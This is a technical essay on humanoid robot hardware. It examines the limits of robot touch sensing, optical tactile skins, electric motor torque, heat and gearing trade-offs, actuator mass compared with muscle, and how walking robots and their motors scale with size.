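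Brooks starts his argument with the successes of machine learning. In speech recognition, image labelling and language models, engineers first convert the sound, images or text into a form that suits the task, even though the systems appear to learn from raw data. Much of that processing builds on older methods of recording and transmitting signals for people to hear, see or read. Touch has no comparable tradition of recording and playback. Brooks concludes that a robot trained on video misses much of the information that guided the human hand.

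Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 mechanoreceptors in the hairless skin of the human hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. A grid with that many taxels would need about 260 wires per hand. AthenaZero's hand has 17 taxels, a thousandth of the human number. Some makers are trying to close the gap, and Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* credits the Sharpa Wave hand with more than 1,000 tactile sensors per fingertip. The type of sensor matters as well as the number. Brooks points out that human receptors specialise, with some responding to gentle pressure, some to the tiny vibrations of a slipping object and others to stretching skin.

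He also describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long.

But she did light the match, and people with numb fingertips can still pick up and hold objects, partly by watching their hands, though they grip harder and struggle with fast movements. People with hook prostheses can even farm, weld and do construction work. A typical hook has two rigid fingers that open when the wearer pulls a cable with the shoulder. It has no skin sensors, but the pull of the cable gives the wearer some sense of force.

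These examples show that people can do much skilled work without rich fingertip touch. They are weaker evidence about robots, because a person with numb fingers still has human eyesight and judgement, and feeling in the rest of the body. Teleoperation can help test whether a robot's software can compensate as well as a person does.

Brooks's evidence therefore better supports the claim that poor touch slows handling and makes it less reliable than the claim that it prevents some tasks altogether. Speed still matters for production, because if poor touch made a robot take four times as long over a delicate assembly step, a factory would need four times as many robots for that step. Factories can often avoid the problem by bolting a tool to the arm or holding the parts in a fixture, but these methods are harder to use for repairs and loose cables.

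Brooks thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids. Figure, one of the two companies whose video training he criticises, has since described a control system that uses fingertip touch sensors. That addresses part of his objection, but fitting sensors to a hand doesn't show that the robot has learned to use them as people do.

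### Reading touch with light

An optical touch sensor measures how contact changes a beam or an image. Because the signal is light, electrical noise from nearby motor drives doesn't disturb it on its way to the detector.

The most direct method puts a camera behind a soft surface. *Towards Artificial Nerves* (Butcher, Ford and colleagues, 2026) describes an established design called the TacTip, a rubber skin with small pins on its inner side. When something presses the skin, the pins tilt, and a camera tracks the white markers on their tips. A single camera cable carries the signals from the entire surface.

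However, the camera needs room to focus, which makes the finger thicker. Wu and colleagues report that most camera-based touch sensors run at 30 to 90 frames a second, so up to 33 ms can pass between images, whereas AthenaZero's pressure sensors take a reading every 5 ms. Cameras also produce a lot of data, a problem that simple taxels avoid. Five fingertip cameras with 640 × 480 colour pixels, running at 30 frames a second, produce 1.1 Gbit/s uncompressed, slightly more than Molex's joint connector can carry. An event camera can reduce this because it sends data only from pixels whose brightness changes. *NeuroTac* (2020) uses one to track the pins inside a soft fingertip.

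A soft waveguide senses touch without a camera, using a transparent strand with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The strand's core has a higher refractive index than the cladding around it, so light that strikes the boundary at a shallow enough angle reflects back into the core. In one waveguide that Wu and colleagues describe, the indices are 1.52 and 1.417, so light reflects completely if it arrives within about 21 degrees of the boundary. Bending or squeezing the strand changes the angles, so some light escapes and less reaches the detector.

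A drop in brightness doesn't show where the contact was, or even whether something touched the finger or the finger just bent. Designers can get more information by crossing waveguides or using colour. One glove in the review has three dyed regions along each finger, so the colour of the light that arrives helps distinguish bending at each of the three joints.

A fibre Bragg grating is a short stretch of optical fibre whose refractive index rises and falls at regular intervals. It reflects one wavelength and lets the others through:

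reflected wavelength = 2 × effective refractive index × spacing of the grating

Pressure on the skin stretches the fibre, which widens the spacing of the grating inside it and shifts the wavelength the grating reflects. Several gratings with different spacings can share one fibre because each reflects its own wavelength, so one fibre can replace many sensor wires.

Temperature also shifts the wavelength. In one fingertip sensor from the review, a force of one newton in the least sensitive direction shifts it by about 0.1 nanometres. Warming a typical grating by 10 °C has roughly the same effect, so the heat of a teacup could look like a firmer grip unless a second measurement corrects for it.

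### A fibre for every pin

Butcher and colleagues' OptiTac sensor adapts the TacTip by moving the camera away from the skin. An array of 217 plastic fibres, each 1 mm thick and 95 mm long, carries light from the skin to the camera. Each pin lines up with one fibre and reflects light into it when undisturbed. Pressing the skin tilts the pin out of line, so the fibre goes dark. A dark patch in the camera image marks the contact directly, and simple geometry gives its centre and width.

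In tests where a robot arm pressed shapes into the skin, OptiTac located contacts to about 0.4 mm, even though its fibres are 1.5 mm apart. This is possible because each press darkens several fibres by different amounts. OptiTac also distinguished an edge, a circle, a square, a triangle and an ellipse with an average accuracy of 96%.

The electrical skin that Li and colleagues built is nearly the opposite design, with a similar number of sensing points spread over a much larger area:

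| | OptiTac | Li and colleagues' skin |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Camera views pins through fibres | Pressure lowers resistance in a grid |
| Sensing points | 217 | 256 |
| Spacing | 1.5 mm | About 9 mm |
| Sensing area | About 4 cm² | 225 cm² |
| Speed | Set by its camera | 120 frames a second |
| Size | 95 mm fibres plus a camera housing | 150 mm square film plus a readout circuit |
| Durability | Repeated bending still to be tested | No wear test reported |

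OptiTac has about 50 sensing points per square centimetre. Butcher and colleagues cite 58 touch receptors per square centimetre in the human palm and 241 in the fingertips, so OptiTac comes close to the palm's density but has only about a fifth of the fingertips'.

Better software can make the same kind of sensor more precise without adding wires, although it doesn't make the skin tougher or cover more of the robot. Butcher and colleagues describe a fibre sensor from 2020 that had location errors of 1.1 to 1.4 mm. When another group rebuilt the design in 2023 and used a different neural network, the errors fell to 0.02 to 0.03 mm.

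### What keeps optical skin off whole robots

Fine detail can largely be captured from a small patch of skin using light. Covering a whole robot is harder, and OptiTac's one-to-one pairing would bring back the original wiring problem. A tightly packed bundle of 217 fibres is about 16 mm thick, and one with 10,000 of the same fibres would be over 10 cm thick. Thinner fibres would help, but they collect less light.

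Sensors that read many points along one fibre avoid the thick bundle. A 2026 skin by Wu and colleagues has three extremely thin fibres in series and can distinguish positions about 1.5 mm apart along their length. The method measures faint reflections from every part of the fibre. A related skin that uses it needs a tunable laser, several light detectors and an oscilloscope, which are difficult to fit inside an arm.

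A small chip doesn't guarantee a small sensor either. In one optical force sensor described in the review, the bare chip measures 5.5 × 5.5 × 0.2 mm, but the complete package measures 58.7 × 42.6 × 21.4 mm, almost 9,000 times the volume.

Large-area optical skins exist, but they are often hybrids that sense touch with light and send the data over wires. An earlier humanoid had modules under urethane foam that detected pressure from light reflected over a short distance, then sent the readings through the body over an electrical bus.

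Wear may be the hardest problem to judge. Pei puts a warehouse robot at 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a fingertip would close on something two to three million times a year. Published strength figures are encouraging. One soft waveguide in the review stretched to more than five times its length before breaking, and another sensor survived 50 times the maximum pressure it can measure. But neither result shows how the sensor's calibration would drift after a million rubs against cardboard. Butcher and colleagues say that OptiTac still needs tests with longer fibres and repeated bending. If a bend leaked light, it could also darken the image and be mistaken for a touch.

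Costs vary widely between the methods. A light source, a plain plastic fibre and a detector are inexpensive. Fibre gratings are costly because they are difficult to make, according to *Miniature Fibre-Optic based Shape Sensing for Robotic Applications using Curved Reflectors* (Osman, Vignesh and Noh, 2024). The instruments that read many points along a fibre add to the cost. For now, a robot maker can more easily justify detailed optical sensing at the fingertips, which do most of the delicate work and cover only a few square centimetres, than over the arms and torso, where a coarse electrical grid can detect a collision.

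## How much force motors and gears can deliver

In the earlier timings of a hand and a leg, moving the limb took more than 90% of the time between a sensor reading and a finished movement. A faster movement needs more torque or a lighter limb. The actuator supplies the torque and often makes up much of the limb's weight.

### Where a motor's torque comes from

An electric motor has a fixed part, the stator, and a spinning part, the rotor, with a thin air gap between them. In most robot motors, the stator holds copper windings and the rotor carries permanent magnets. Current in the windings interacts with the magnets' field to produce a force along the rotor's surface, which turns the rotor. The force per square metre of that surface is the magnetic shear stress, σ.

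A rotor of radius r and length ℓ has a curved surface of area 2πrℓ, so the total force is σ × 2πrℓ. This force acts at a distance r from the axis, which gives a torque of:

τ = 2πσr²ℓ

Doubling a motor's length doubles its torque, but doubling its radius quadruples it, so robot motors tend to be wide and flat. Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026) credit this relation between size and torque to a 1987 paper on sizing electrical machines in *Draft*, an MIT paper on a tool for designing robots. The motor in *Comparative Analysis of High-Torque-Density Permanent Magnet Motors*, a 2026 study for humanoid joints, has a rotor ring only 1 mm thick, which lets the air gap sit farther from the axis. The designers chose that thickness because of the difficulty of machining.

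According to *Electric motor scaling laws and inertia in robot actuators*, an engineer's 2026 blog post, σ generally tops out at 10 to 20 pounds per square inch, or about 70 to 140 kilopascals (kPa). At 100 kPa, a motor with an air gap 3 cm from the axis and 2 cm long produces:

2π × 100,000 × 0.03² × 0.02 = 11.3 N·m

To deliver 100 N·m at a knee, this motor would need gears with a reduction of about 9.

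The shear stress is roughly the magnetic field in the gap multiplied by the current per metre of circumference. Saturation limits the field, because the stator's steel, which guides the field across the gap, can carry little more once it reaches around 2 tesla. Extra current then adds less and less torque. In *Quasi-Direct Drive Actuation for a Lightweight Hip Exoskeleton*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2020) simulated a motor they had designed for a wearable robot that helps people walk, and the magnets alone brought its stator to as much as 1.9 tesla. Heat limits the current, usually long before the steel saturates if the motor must push for more than a few seconds.

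### Peak torque and continuous torque

Below saturation, a motor's torque rises in proportion to current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat.

Yu and colleagues measured how much heat their actuator could tolerate. They held the output still and ran different currents through the motor in a 22 °C room with no added cooling, for up to 15 minutes or until the stator reached 100 °C. At 7.5 amperes, the actuator could sustain 17.5 N·m. At 18 amperes, it would produce about 42 N·m, based on its calibrated ratio of torque to current. The actuator weighs 0.777 kg, including its 8:1 gears and electronics, so its torque density is 54 N·m/kg at peak and 22.5 N·m/kg continuously.

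With a winding resistance of 0.58 ohms, the two currents produce very different amounts of heat:

7.5² × 0.58 = 33 watts
18² × 0.58 = 188 watts

Still air removes an estimated 10 to 20 watts per square metre for each degree a surface is above its surroundings, according to the blog post. The actuator's shell has an area of about 0.037 m² and reached 62.7 °C at its hottest, about 41 degrees above the room. At that temperature it would lose 15 to 30 watts by this estimate, close to the 33 watts the windings produced. To shed 188 watts in the same way, the shell would have to be about 235 degrees hotter than the room. The motor can deliver its peak torque only until its metal warms up, which would take less than a minute.

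Better cooling raises the continuous torque limit without changing the magnets or windings. The same author estimates that good airflow removes two to four times as much heat as still air. Since torque grows with the square root of heat, that would allow 1.4 to 2 times as much continuous torque. Peak torque would not change if saturation set it.

*Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) shows heat limiting a whole robot. The four-legged machine ran at over 10 m/s for 86 seconds. As the motors warmed, their magnets weakened and their windings gained resistance, so each ampere produced less torque and more heat. Running still took nearly all the torque the motors could produce, which left less and less for correcting a stumble. The team concluded that sustained running is limited more by temperature and this shrinking reserve than by top speed.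 AthenaZero has the same problem at low speed when it holds 2 kg at full stretch.

### What gears give and take

As in AthenaZero's finger, a gear reduction of N multiplies torque by N but reflected inertia by N². The inertia grows faster because the rotor has to accelerate N times as fast as the joint, and the gears multiply the torque this takes by N at the joint.

A higher reduction also reduces heat, because the motor has to supply only 1/N of the joint's torque. If the rotor's inertia is J, the winding resistance R and the torque per ampere k, then:

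reflected inertia = N² × J
heat = R × (τ / (N × k))²

For Yu and colleagues' motor holding 16 N·m at the joint, and ignoring losses in the gears, different reductions would give:

| Gear reduction | Heat in the windings | Reflected inertia | Top speed compared with 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 111 W | 0.0014 kg·m² | Double |
| 8 | 28 W | 0.0057 kg·m² | Same |
| 16 | 7 W | 0.023 kg·m² | Half |

The 4:1 version would move most easily when pushed, but it would overheat because the actuator can shed only about 33 watts of heat. The 16:1 version would stay cool but move slowly and resist being pushed.

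Multiplying the two formulas cancels N, so for a given motor and joint torque, reflected inertia times heat is constant. Changing the gear ratio lowers one only by raising the other.

The blog post extends this to motors of different sizes. Halving a motor's diameter while keeping its length and heat the same reduces its torque to 1/(2√2) of the original, so it needs a gear reduction of 2√2 to match the larger motor. The smaller rotor has an eighth of the inertia, but the gears multiply that by the square of their ratio, which is 8, so the reflected inertia at the joint is exactly the same. The author checked this against one manufacturer's catalogue. Apart from the shortest motors, designs with the same torque and heat had reflected inertias within a factor of about 1.5, even though their gear ratios and motor masses varied about a hundredfold.

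But the smaller motor has less surface to shed the heat. *Reacting to Contact* (Bhatia, Mason and Johnson, 2022) scaled a commercial motor down from 60 mm across to 10 mm, using a law that accounts for cooling. The small motor needed a gear reduction of 88 to match the torque of the large motor without gears, and its reflected inertia was six times as high. This agrees with the blog post's formula: with a sixth of the surface, the small motor can shed only a sixth of the heat, so its reflected inertia must be six times as high. A robot therefore can't combine small, highly geared motors with a light touch unless it has better cooling or better motors.

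Both calculations treat gears as weightless and frictionless. Bhatia and colleagues tested the effect of real gears by swinging a short arm into a force sensor, using either a direct-drive motor (one without gears) or the same type of motor with 9:1 gears. The controller monitored the motor current and reversed the arm when it detected contact, which happened at about 3 newtons without gears and about 40 newtons with them. A model fitted to the collisions put the arm's effective mass at 0.10 to 0.15 kg without gears and about 20 kg with them, though the fit was poorer for the geared arm.

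Gearboxes with similar ratios can differ a lot in how strongly they resist being moved. When someone wearing Yu and colleagues' exoskeleton moved their leg with the power off, the 8:1 actuator resisted with only about 0.4 N·m, equivalent to about 3.5 newtons at the end of an arm as long as Bhatia's. Part of the difference is due to the tests, since a swinging leg is much gentler than a collision.

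### Planetary, strain-wave and screw drives

In a planetary gearbox, a central gear turns several smaller gears that roll around the inside of a toothed ring. The smaller gears share the load, which makes the gearbox strong for its size. A single stage usually gives a reduction of less than 10, and roboticists call an actuator with such a low ratio quasi-direct drive. Adding stages raises the ratio but also adds friction and play between the teeth.

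A strain-wave gearbox, often sold as a Harmonic Drive, contains a thin, flexible toothed cup inside a rigid ring that has two more teeth. An oval plug turns inside the cup and presses it against the ring at two points. Each full turn of the plug turns the cup backward by two teeth, so a cup with 200 teeth gives a reduction of 100 in one compact stage. The gearbox has almost no play, which suits precise robot arms, but the thin cup is vulnerable to shocks.

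In a linear drive, the motor turns a screw, and a nut on the screw pushes a lever at the joint. If the nut advances 5 mm per turn and pushes 50 mm from the joint's axis, the reduction is about 2π × 50/5, or 63. The reduction changes as the joint bends, because the angle between the lever and the screw changes.

Burden (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, collected peak torque densities for actuators of each type. The table combines them with the other measurements above:

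| Drive | Peak torque density | Shock | Feel through the motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drive | 14 N·m/kg | No teeth to break | Best, contact noticed at about 3 N |
| Planetary, 6:1 to 9:1 | 54 to 86 N·m/kg | Good, with little inertia behind the teeth | Good to poor, depending on friction |
| Strain-wave, 100:1 | 101 N·m/kg, or 48 with a spring | Poor without a spring | Poor |
| Ball screw with a spring | 72 to 164 N·m/kg | The spring absorbs some of it | Poor, so the spring measures force |

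The highest figure, for a powered ankle, leaves out the mass of the ankle's structure. The spring in the table sits between the gears and the joint, an arrangement called series elastic actuation. The spring softens blows before they reach the gears, and measuring its stretch gives the force, but it also delays the motor's push. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, a 100:1 actuator with a spring could follow torque commands that oscillated up to 4 times a second. Their own 8:1 actuator could follow up to 73 oscillations a second in the simulation and 62 in a test. Part of the difference between the two actuators comes from their different motors.

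A running robot cannot avoid shocks because every footfall is a collision. Burden argues that each impact ends too quickly for the actuator to control, so the robot needs either low reflected inertia or a spring. Honda's ASIMO, a humanoid with strain-wave gears and no springs, walked stiffly and used a lot of energy. In Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* (August 2026), the roboticist Jonathan Hurst predicts large joints will use cycloidal gears, in which a lobed disc wobbles inside a ring. He expects versions with rolling contacts to have low friction and resist wear from repeated impacts well. Hurst has a stake in Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit.

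### What 100 newton-metres weighs

To find out how much torque costs in weight, Nguyen and colleagues compiled data on 114 actuators, nearly all of them commercial products from 11 vendors. Each was a complete module with its motor, gears, bearings and housing. Across the 103 geared modules used for the fit, mass in kilograms follows the peak torque τ in newton-metres:

mass ≈ 0.0653 × τ^0.666

Predicting each actuator's mass from the others gave a typical error of 28%. The formula gives about 1.4 kg for 100 N·m and about 2.2 kg for 200 N·m, so doubling the torque adds only about 59% to the mass. *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (2026) finds disagreement in the literature over how motor torque scales.

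For a given output torque, the gear ratio makes little difference to the module's mass. A small motor with large gears weighs about as much as a large motor with small gears, so the choice between them depends mainly on heat, speed and feel.

The survey leaves out custom motors built into a robot's structure, so the best designs can exceed its trend. It also uses peak torque ratings. If the 2.4-to-1 ratio of peak to continuous torque in Yu and colleagues' actuator is typical, a 1.4 kg module rated at 100 N·m could sustain only about 42 N·m.

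Nguyen and colleagues also report that actuators make up a median of 54% of a humanoid's mass and 45% of a four-legged robot's. They did not weigh the parts, and appear to have estimated these shares from the joints' torque limits. If the estimate is right, halving the mass of every actuator would make a humanoid 27% lighter. The lighter robot would need less torque to move itself. If the required torque falls in proportion to the robot's weight, then by the survey's formula, the actuators could shrink again, making the robot about a third lighter overall. No other part offers a weight saving that large. Heavier actuators would have the reverse effect, adding more to the robot's weight than their own extra mass.

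### Muscle and its imitations

Muscle is the usual standard for robot actuators, and motors do better against it than their reputation suggests:

| Measure | Muscle | Electric motors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Force per area | About 200 kPa of cross-section | 70 to 140 kPa at the air gap, at peak |
| Peak torque per kilogram | 6 to 133 N·m | 14 to 164 N·m |
| Power per kilogram | 50 to 350 W | 1,000 to 10,000 W for a bare motor, 94 to 426 W with gears and a spring |
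| Efficiency | About 25% of the energy in food | Over 80% in good conditions, 20 to 47% in simulated running |
| Bandwidth | Roughly 7 cycles a second | 62 cycles a second with 8:1 gears |

*Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles* finds that force per area changes little between single molecules and whole muscles. *The force has limits* (Hess, Katira and Rodriguez, 2024) suggests that one law relates force to mass in both molecular motors and large machines. Muscle has an advantage over electric motors because it pulls across its whole cross-section, while an electric motor produces force only at its air gap and needs heavy steel and magnets around it.

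Muscles vary widely in Burden's figures for torque and power. The large thigh muscles of a greyhound, which are suited to speed, produce only 6 to 10 N·m/kg, while the muscles that bend a human elbow produce 133 N·m/kg. Burden concludes that electric motors match or beat muscle except at very small sizes.

However, this power comparison overstates motors' advantage. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) notes that such figures often leave out the transmission, while muscle also does some of the work of a robot's battery and electronics. Complete actuators lose most of this advantage. *Compliant actuators that mimic biological muscle performance* (2023) lists compact series elastic actuators at roughly 85 to 112 W/kg, slightly below the 117 W/kg that Burden gives for human knee muscles during several minutes of cycling.

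Efficiency depends heavily on the task. A motor holding a weight still does no mechanical work, so its efficiency is zero, as is that of a tensed muscle. Nguyen and colleagues simulated three running quadrupeds, counting only heat in the windings as a loss. The robot with 6:1 gears turned 20% of its electrical power into motion, and one with 20:1 gears turned 47%. The robots also differed in size and build, but a motor with lower gearing does have to produce more torque to deliver the same torque at the joint. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) therefore proposes testing each joint at the angles and speeds where people do the most mechanical work. It warns that a joint with 40% efficiency would drain the battery quickly and produce too much heat.

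The bandwidth figure for muscle is an estimate based on More and Donelan's formulas, in which muscle accounts for about 50 ms of the reflex delay in a 70 kg mammal. A system that takes 50 ms to build up its force can follow about 7 cycles a second. A lightly geared motor responds far faster, so a robot can use control to imitate some of muscle's natural softness.

Artificial muscles are meant to provide that softness directly. In an electrohydraulic muscle, a voltage pulls two electrodes together around a pouch of liquid, pushing the liquid to the other end of the pouch, which bulges and shortens. *Low Voltage Electrohydraulic Actuators for Untethered Robotics* (2023) reports an average of 50 to 75 W/kg while contracting, with a peak of 133 W/kg. That is comparable with mammalian muscle, but it takes 1,100 to 1,300 volts, which is low for this technology. A complete robot would also have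 to carry the high-voltage electronics. In August 2026, Hurst described polymer muscles as "still far away", though his company's investment in conventional actuators gives him a reason to think so.

### Why hands are the hardest case

A knee has room for a wide motor, but a finger doesn't, and torque falls with the square of the radius. Bhatia and colleagues calculate that their 10 mm motor, which is 12.5 mm long, could sustain about 0.006 N·m. To press with 12 newtons at the end of an 8 cm finger, roughly what Aero Hand Open delivers, the knuckle needs:

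12 × 0.08 = 0.96 N·m

The motor would therefore need a reduction of about 160, even with perfect gears. Its rotor has an inertia of only 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ kg·m², but the gears multiply this by about 26,000, to about seven times the inertia of a 30 g finger. When the finger hits a table, the gear teeth have to stop the rotor as well as the finger. Friction in the gears also masks light contact at the motor, so the hand needs separate touch sensors and their wiring.

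Hurst would put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, as human muscles do. He expects the space to be so tight that the motors will still need high gear reductions, so a push on the fingertip won't turn them backwards. He would add springs to absorb impacts and measure force, and replace the tendons as they wear out, like the soles of the feet. This design also moves the motors' heat into the forearm, and Figure named heat as one reason for the forearm failures at BMW.

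*Multilayer microhydraulic actuators with speed and force configurations*, a 2021 paper, proposes tiny hydraulic actuators for fingers, where there is too little space for a motor and gears. The actuators produce more torque per kilogram than biological joints and need no gears. The measurements cover only the actuators, and a working hand would also need them to last for hundreds of thousands of grasps.

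### How fast motors improve

The longest record comes from induction motors, the workhorses of factories, whose stators induce currents in a rotor that has no magnets. de Souza, Salotti and colleagues (2022), in *A Performance Evaluation of Three-Phase Induction Electric Motors between 1945 and 2020*, traced the mass needed for each kilowatt in small motors:

| Year | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|
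| 1891 | 86 kg |
| 1984 | 6.8 kg |
| 2000 | 4.8 kg |
| 2020 | 8.6 kg |

From 1891 to 2000, motors' power per kilogram grew 18-fold, or about 2.7% a year, doubling roughly every 26 years. It grew as ball bearings replaced bulky oil-lubricated bearings, cast aluminium rotors replaced heavier ones, and varnish replaced cotton insulation, which took up more room around the wires. After 2000, power per kilogram fell because governments set minimum efficiency standards, which manufacturers met by using more copper and steel. The extra weight is acceptable in a factory motor bolted to the floor but not in a robot's arm.

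No comparably long record exists for robot actuators, but the 2026 survey's formula for predicting an actuator's mass from its peak torque lets us compare older designs with current ones. Yu and colleagues' 2020 actuator has a peak torque of 42 N·m and weighs 0.777 kg, while the formula predicts 0.79 kg. Burden lists 313 N·m and 3.65 kg for an actuator from MIT's Cheetah robot, published in 2017. The formula predicts 3.0 kg, and the difference is smaller than its typical error.

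Two research designs can't establish a trend, especially since a laboratory can use parts that aren't in any catalogue. Published ratings also vary. *Stanford Doggo* (2019) puts the actuators of the MIT Cheetah 2 at 58 N·m/kg, whereas Burden's figures for the 2017 publication give 86 N·m/kg. Doggo's own mechanism reached only 17.8 N·m/kg. Still, the comparison shows no sign that torque per kilogram doubles every few years. Forethought's estimate that robot technology doubles every one to four years could be right only if other things, such as price or control, improved much faster than the motors.

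Vehicle motors are setting records for power per kilogram. MIT built a one-megawatt machine in 2025 that delivers 17.1 kW/kg. The British company YASA claims more than twice the 28 kW/kg of a rival car motor, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New 28-pound electric motor out-powers a Tesla Model S Plaid*. Dnistran (2025), in *This Tiny Electric Motor Is As Powerful As Four Tesla Motors Combined*, calls that record unofficial. If YASA's claim is right, 9 grams of such a motor could supply the 480 watts of the climbing knee described earlier. But power is torque multiplied by speed, and these motors get much of their power from spinning fast. A knee turns slowly, so it would need very high gear ratios to use that power.

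Engineers disagree about how much better robot motors can get. Hurst expects much more torque per kilogram from better magnetic materials, better manufacturing and new layouts such as YASA's axial-flux design, in which the rotor and stator face each other like stacked discs. The engineer argues in the blog post that the layout hardly matters, and compares motors of different sizes by dividing force by the square root of the product of heat and mass. Most ordinary motors in the post's catalogue score 11 to 15, and a large axial-flux motor similar to YASA's scores about 13.9. Copper in an ideal field of one tesla would score 82, but that calculation leaves out the magnets and steel a real motor needs to create the field.

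This score ignores cooling and saturation, so axial-flux motors could still do better on both. Better magnetic steel would also raise the limit. These are the kind of improvements in materials and manufacturing that made induction motors lighter over a century. If robot actuators lost weight at the rate those motors did before 2000, they would be about 23% lighter after ten years. A humanoid whose actuators make up the same share of its weight as today would then be about 13% lighter, before counting any further weight reductions this makes possible.

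## What changes when a robot is made smaller or larger

Motors may take decades to get much lighter, but a robot's size can change with the next design. Forethought expects machines to shrink as factories improve. But a robot's speed, weight and strength change at different rates as its size changes, so a half-size copy of a good robot may not work.

### Why long legs walk faster

A walking robot's body swings over the foot on the ground like an upside-down pendulum. Its natural swing rate is:

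swing rate = √(m × g × d / I)

Here m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the distance from the foot to the centre of mass, and I is the moment of inertia about the foot. If the robot keeps its proportions, d grows in step with the leg length L, and I grows in step with mL². The mass cancels out, which leaves a swing rate proportional to 1/√L. The length of a step is proportional to L, so (with ∝ meaning "is proportional to"):

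speed ∝ L × 1/√L = √L

A robot with legs four times as long therefore takes half as many steps per second and walks twice as fast.

The hip needs torque to support the body and to swing the leg. When the body leans, its weight acts at a distance proportional to the robot's length L, so supporting it takes a torque proportional to mL, where m is the robot's mass. Swinging the leg takes a torque equal to the leg's inertia, which is proportional to mL², times its angular acceleration. The swing rate is proportional to 1/√L and the acceleration to its square, 1/L, so this torque is also proportional to mL. At constant density, mass grows as L³ and the required torque as L⁴, so a robot twice as large in every dimension needs 16 times the torque.

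*Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots*, by Oke and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tests these laws on two simple walkers. Mugatu has 15 cm legs and weighs 900 g, while Zippy has 2.5 cm legs and weighs 25 g. Each consists of two rigid halves joined by one motor at the hip. The team tuned a simulation of each robot until its movements matched those of the real one. They then varied leg length from 0.02 to 1.2 m and looked for the smallest torque that kept the robot walking.

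Speed grew as L^0.47 to L^0.51, close to the square root of L. At constant density, the torque grew as L^3.90 for Zippy and L^4.07 for Mugatu. Zippy was faster than Mugatu at every size, so the laws predict how a design's speed changes with size but not which design is best. Neither robot has knees or corrects its balance, and the simulations leave out gear losses and impact damage, so a humanoid may follow different exponents.

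### Larger walking robots are less dense

Oke and colleagues also surveyed 50 legged robots, including 30 bipeds, to see how mass changes with leg length L, measured as the height of the hip when the robot stands. The mass of bipeds grew as about L^1.9, far more slowly than the L³ expected of solid objects. Four-legged robots came closer, at L^2.7. Mugatu and Zippy fit the biped trend, since Mugatu's legs are about six times as long as Zippy's and it weighs 36 times as much.

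On this trend, a biped with legs twice as long weighs about four times as much instead of eight, so it needs about eight times the torque instead of 16. When the team repeated the simulations with mass growing as L², the torque exponents fell to 2.92 for Zippy and 3.49 for Mugatu. Mugatu's figure is well above the predicted 3, so the simple law can underestimate the torque a larger robot needs.

The team suggests that large bipeds are relatively light because a bigger robot doesn't need a proportionally bigger computer, large motors generally perform better than small ones, and small parts are hard to make. The survey can't show that any particular robot would follow the trend if its designers resized it. Among the 20 bipeds with an upper body, leg length accounts for only 59% of the variation in mass.

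### How quickly motors weaken as they shrink

Whether a smaller robot can still walk depends on whether its motors lose torque faster than it loses weight. Researchers disagree about this. Oke and colleagues found published scaling laws for motor torque ranging from L³ to L⁵, where L is length. They attribute the range of theoretical values to different assumptions about magnetism, current density (the current per square millimetre of copper) and cooling.

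The lowest exponent follows from the torque equation for motors, if the force per square metre of rotor surface is the same at any size. That requires the same magnetic field and the same current per metre of circumference. A smaller motor has a shallower layer of copper, so its current density must be higher. *Spline-Based Rotor and Stator Optimization of a Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor* (2024) warns that this can give unrealistic results, because current density can't rise without limit.

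Heat sets a more realistic limit. The windings produce heat in proportion to their volume times the square of the current density, while the motor sheds heat in proportion to its surface area. A half-size motor has twice as much surface for its volume, so it can tolerate √2 times the current density. Torque therefore grows as L^3.5, which agrees with the formula in *Towards a formal framework for integrated design-optimization and control of mechatronic systems* for motors with the same cooling.

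If the current density stays the same at every size, torque grows as L⁴. *Geometric Scaling Laws for Axial Flux Permanent Magnet Motors* (2024) uses this exponent for motors that fit inside vehicle wheels. In a motor without permanent magnets, coils also create the magnetic field, which gets weaker as the coils shrink. Torque then grows as L⁵, the exponent that Spletzer's *Scaling Laws for Mesoscale and Microscale Systems* (1999) gives for electromagnetic motors.

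The table shows the effect of halving every dimension of a robot and its motors. The robot needs 1/16 of the original torque if its density stays the same, or 1/8 if its mass follows the biped trend. The last two columns divide the motors' remaining torque by the torque the robot needs, so a value below 1 means the robot has become relatively weaker.

| What stays the same | Motor torque grows as | Torque left | Supply/need, same density | Supply/need, biped trend |
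|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force per area of rotor | L³ | 1/8 | 2 | 1 |
| Winding temperature and type of cooling | L^3.5 | 1/11 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Current density, with permanent magnets | L⁴ | 1/16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Current density, without permanent magnets | L⁵ | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If density stays constant as a robot shrinks, the exponent determines whether the smaller robot has spare torque. But if small robots are as heavy as the survey suggests, they have no advantage under any of the exponents.

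The exponent also varies between measurements of real motors. *Scalability of resonant motor-driven flapping wing propulsion systems* fits trends to tiny motors from the manufacturer Faulhaber. Torque per ampere grows as mass^0.93 and winding resistance as mass^0.36, so the torque for each square root of a watt of heat grows as about mass^0.75. A larger motor also has more surface to shed heat, so its continuous torque grows faster, as about mass^1.08, or roughly L^3.2 at constant density. The resistance trend is based on only six motors, so this exponent is approximate.

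Complete actuators shrink less well. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, peak torque grows as mass^1.5, or L^4.5 at constant density. Halving an actuator's length would therefore leave about 1/23 of its torque, less than the 1/16 that a half-size robot needs. The gearbox, bearings and housing probably explain part of the difference, because they may take up a larger share of a small actuator. The survey covers actuators from 0.19 to 9.3 kg, so its trend may not hold for insect-sized or giant robots.

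Rodriguez and Hess examine how motor performance changes with size in *Scaling of electric motor performance in theory and practice* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues say the study covers "seven decades of electric motors", which could mean 70 years of designs or a ten-million-fold range in size. They also note that it leaves out gearboxes, so it can't give the scaling exponent for a complete robot joint.

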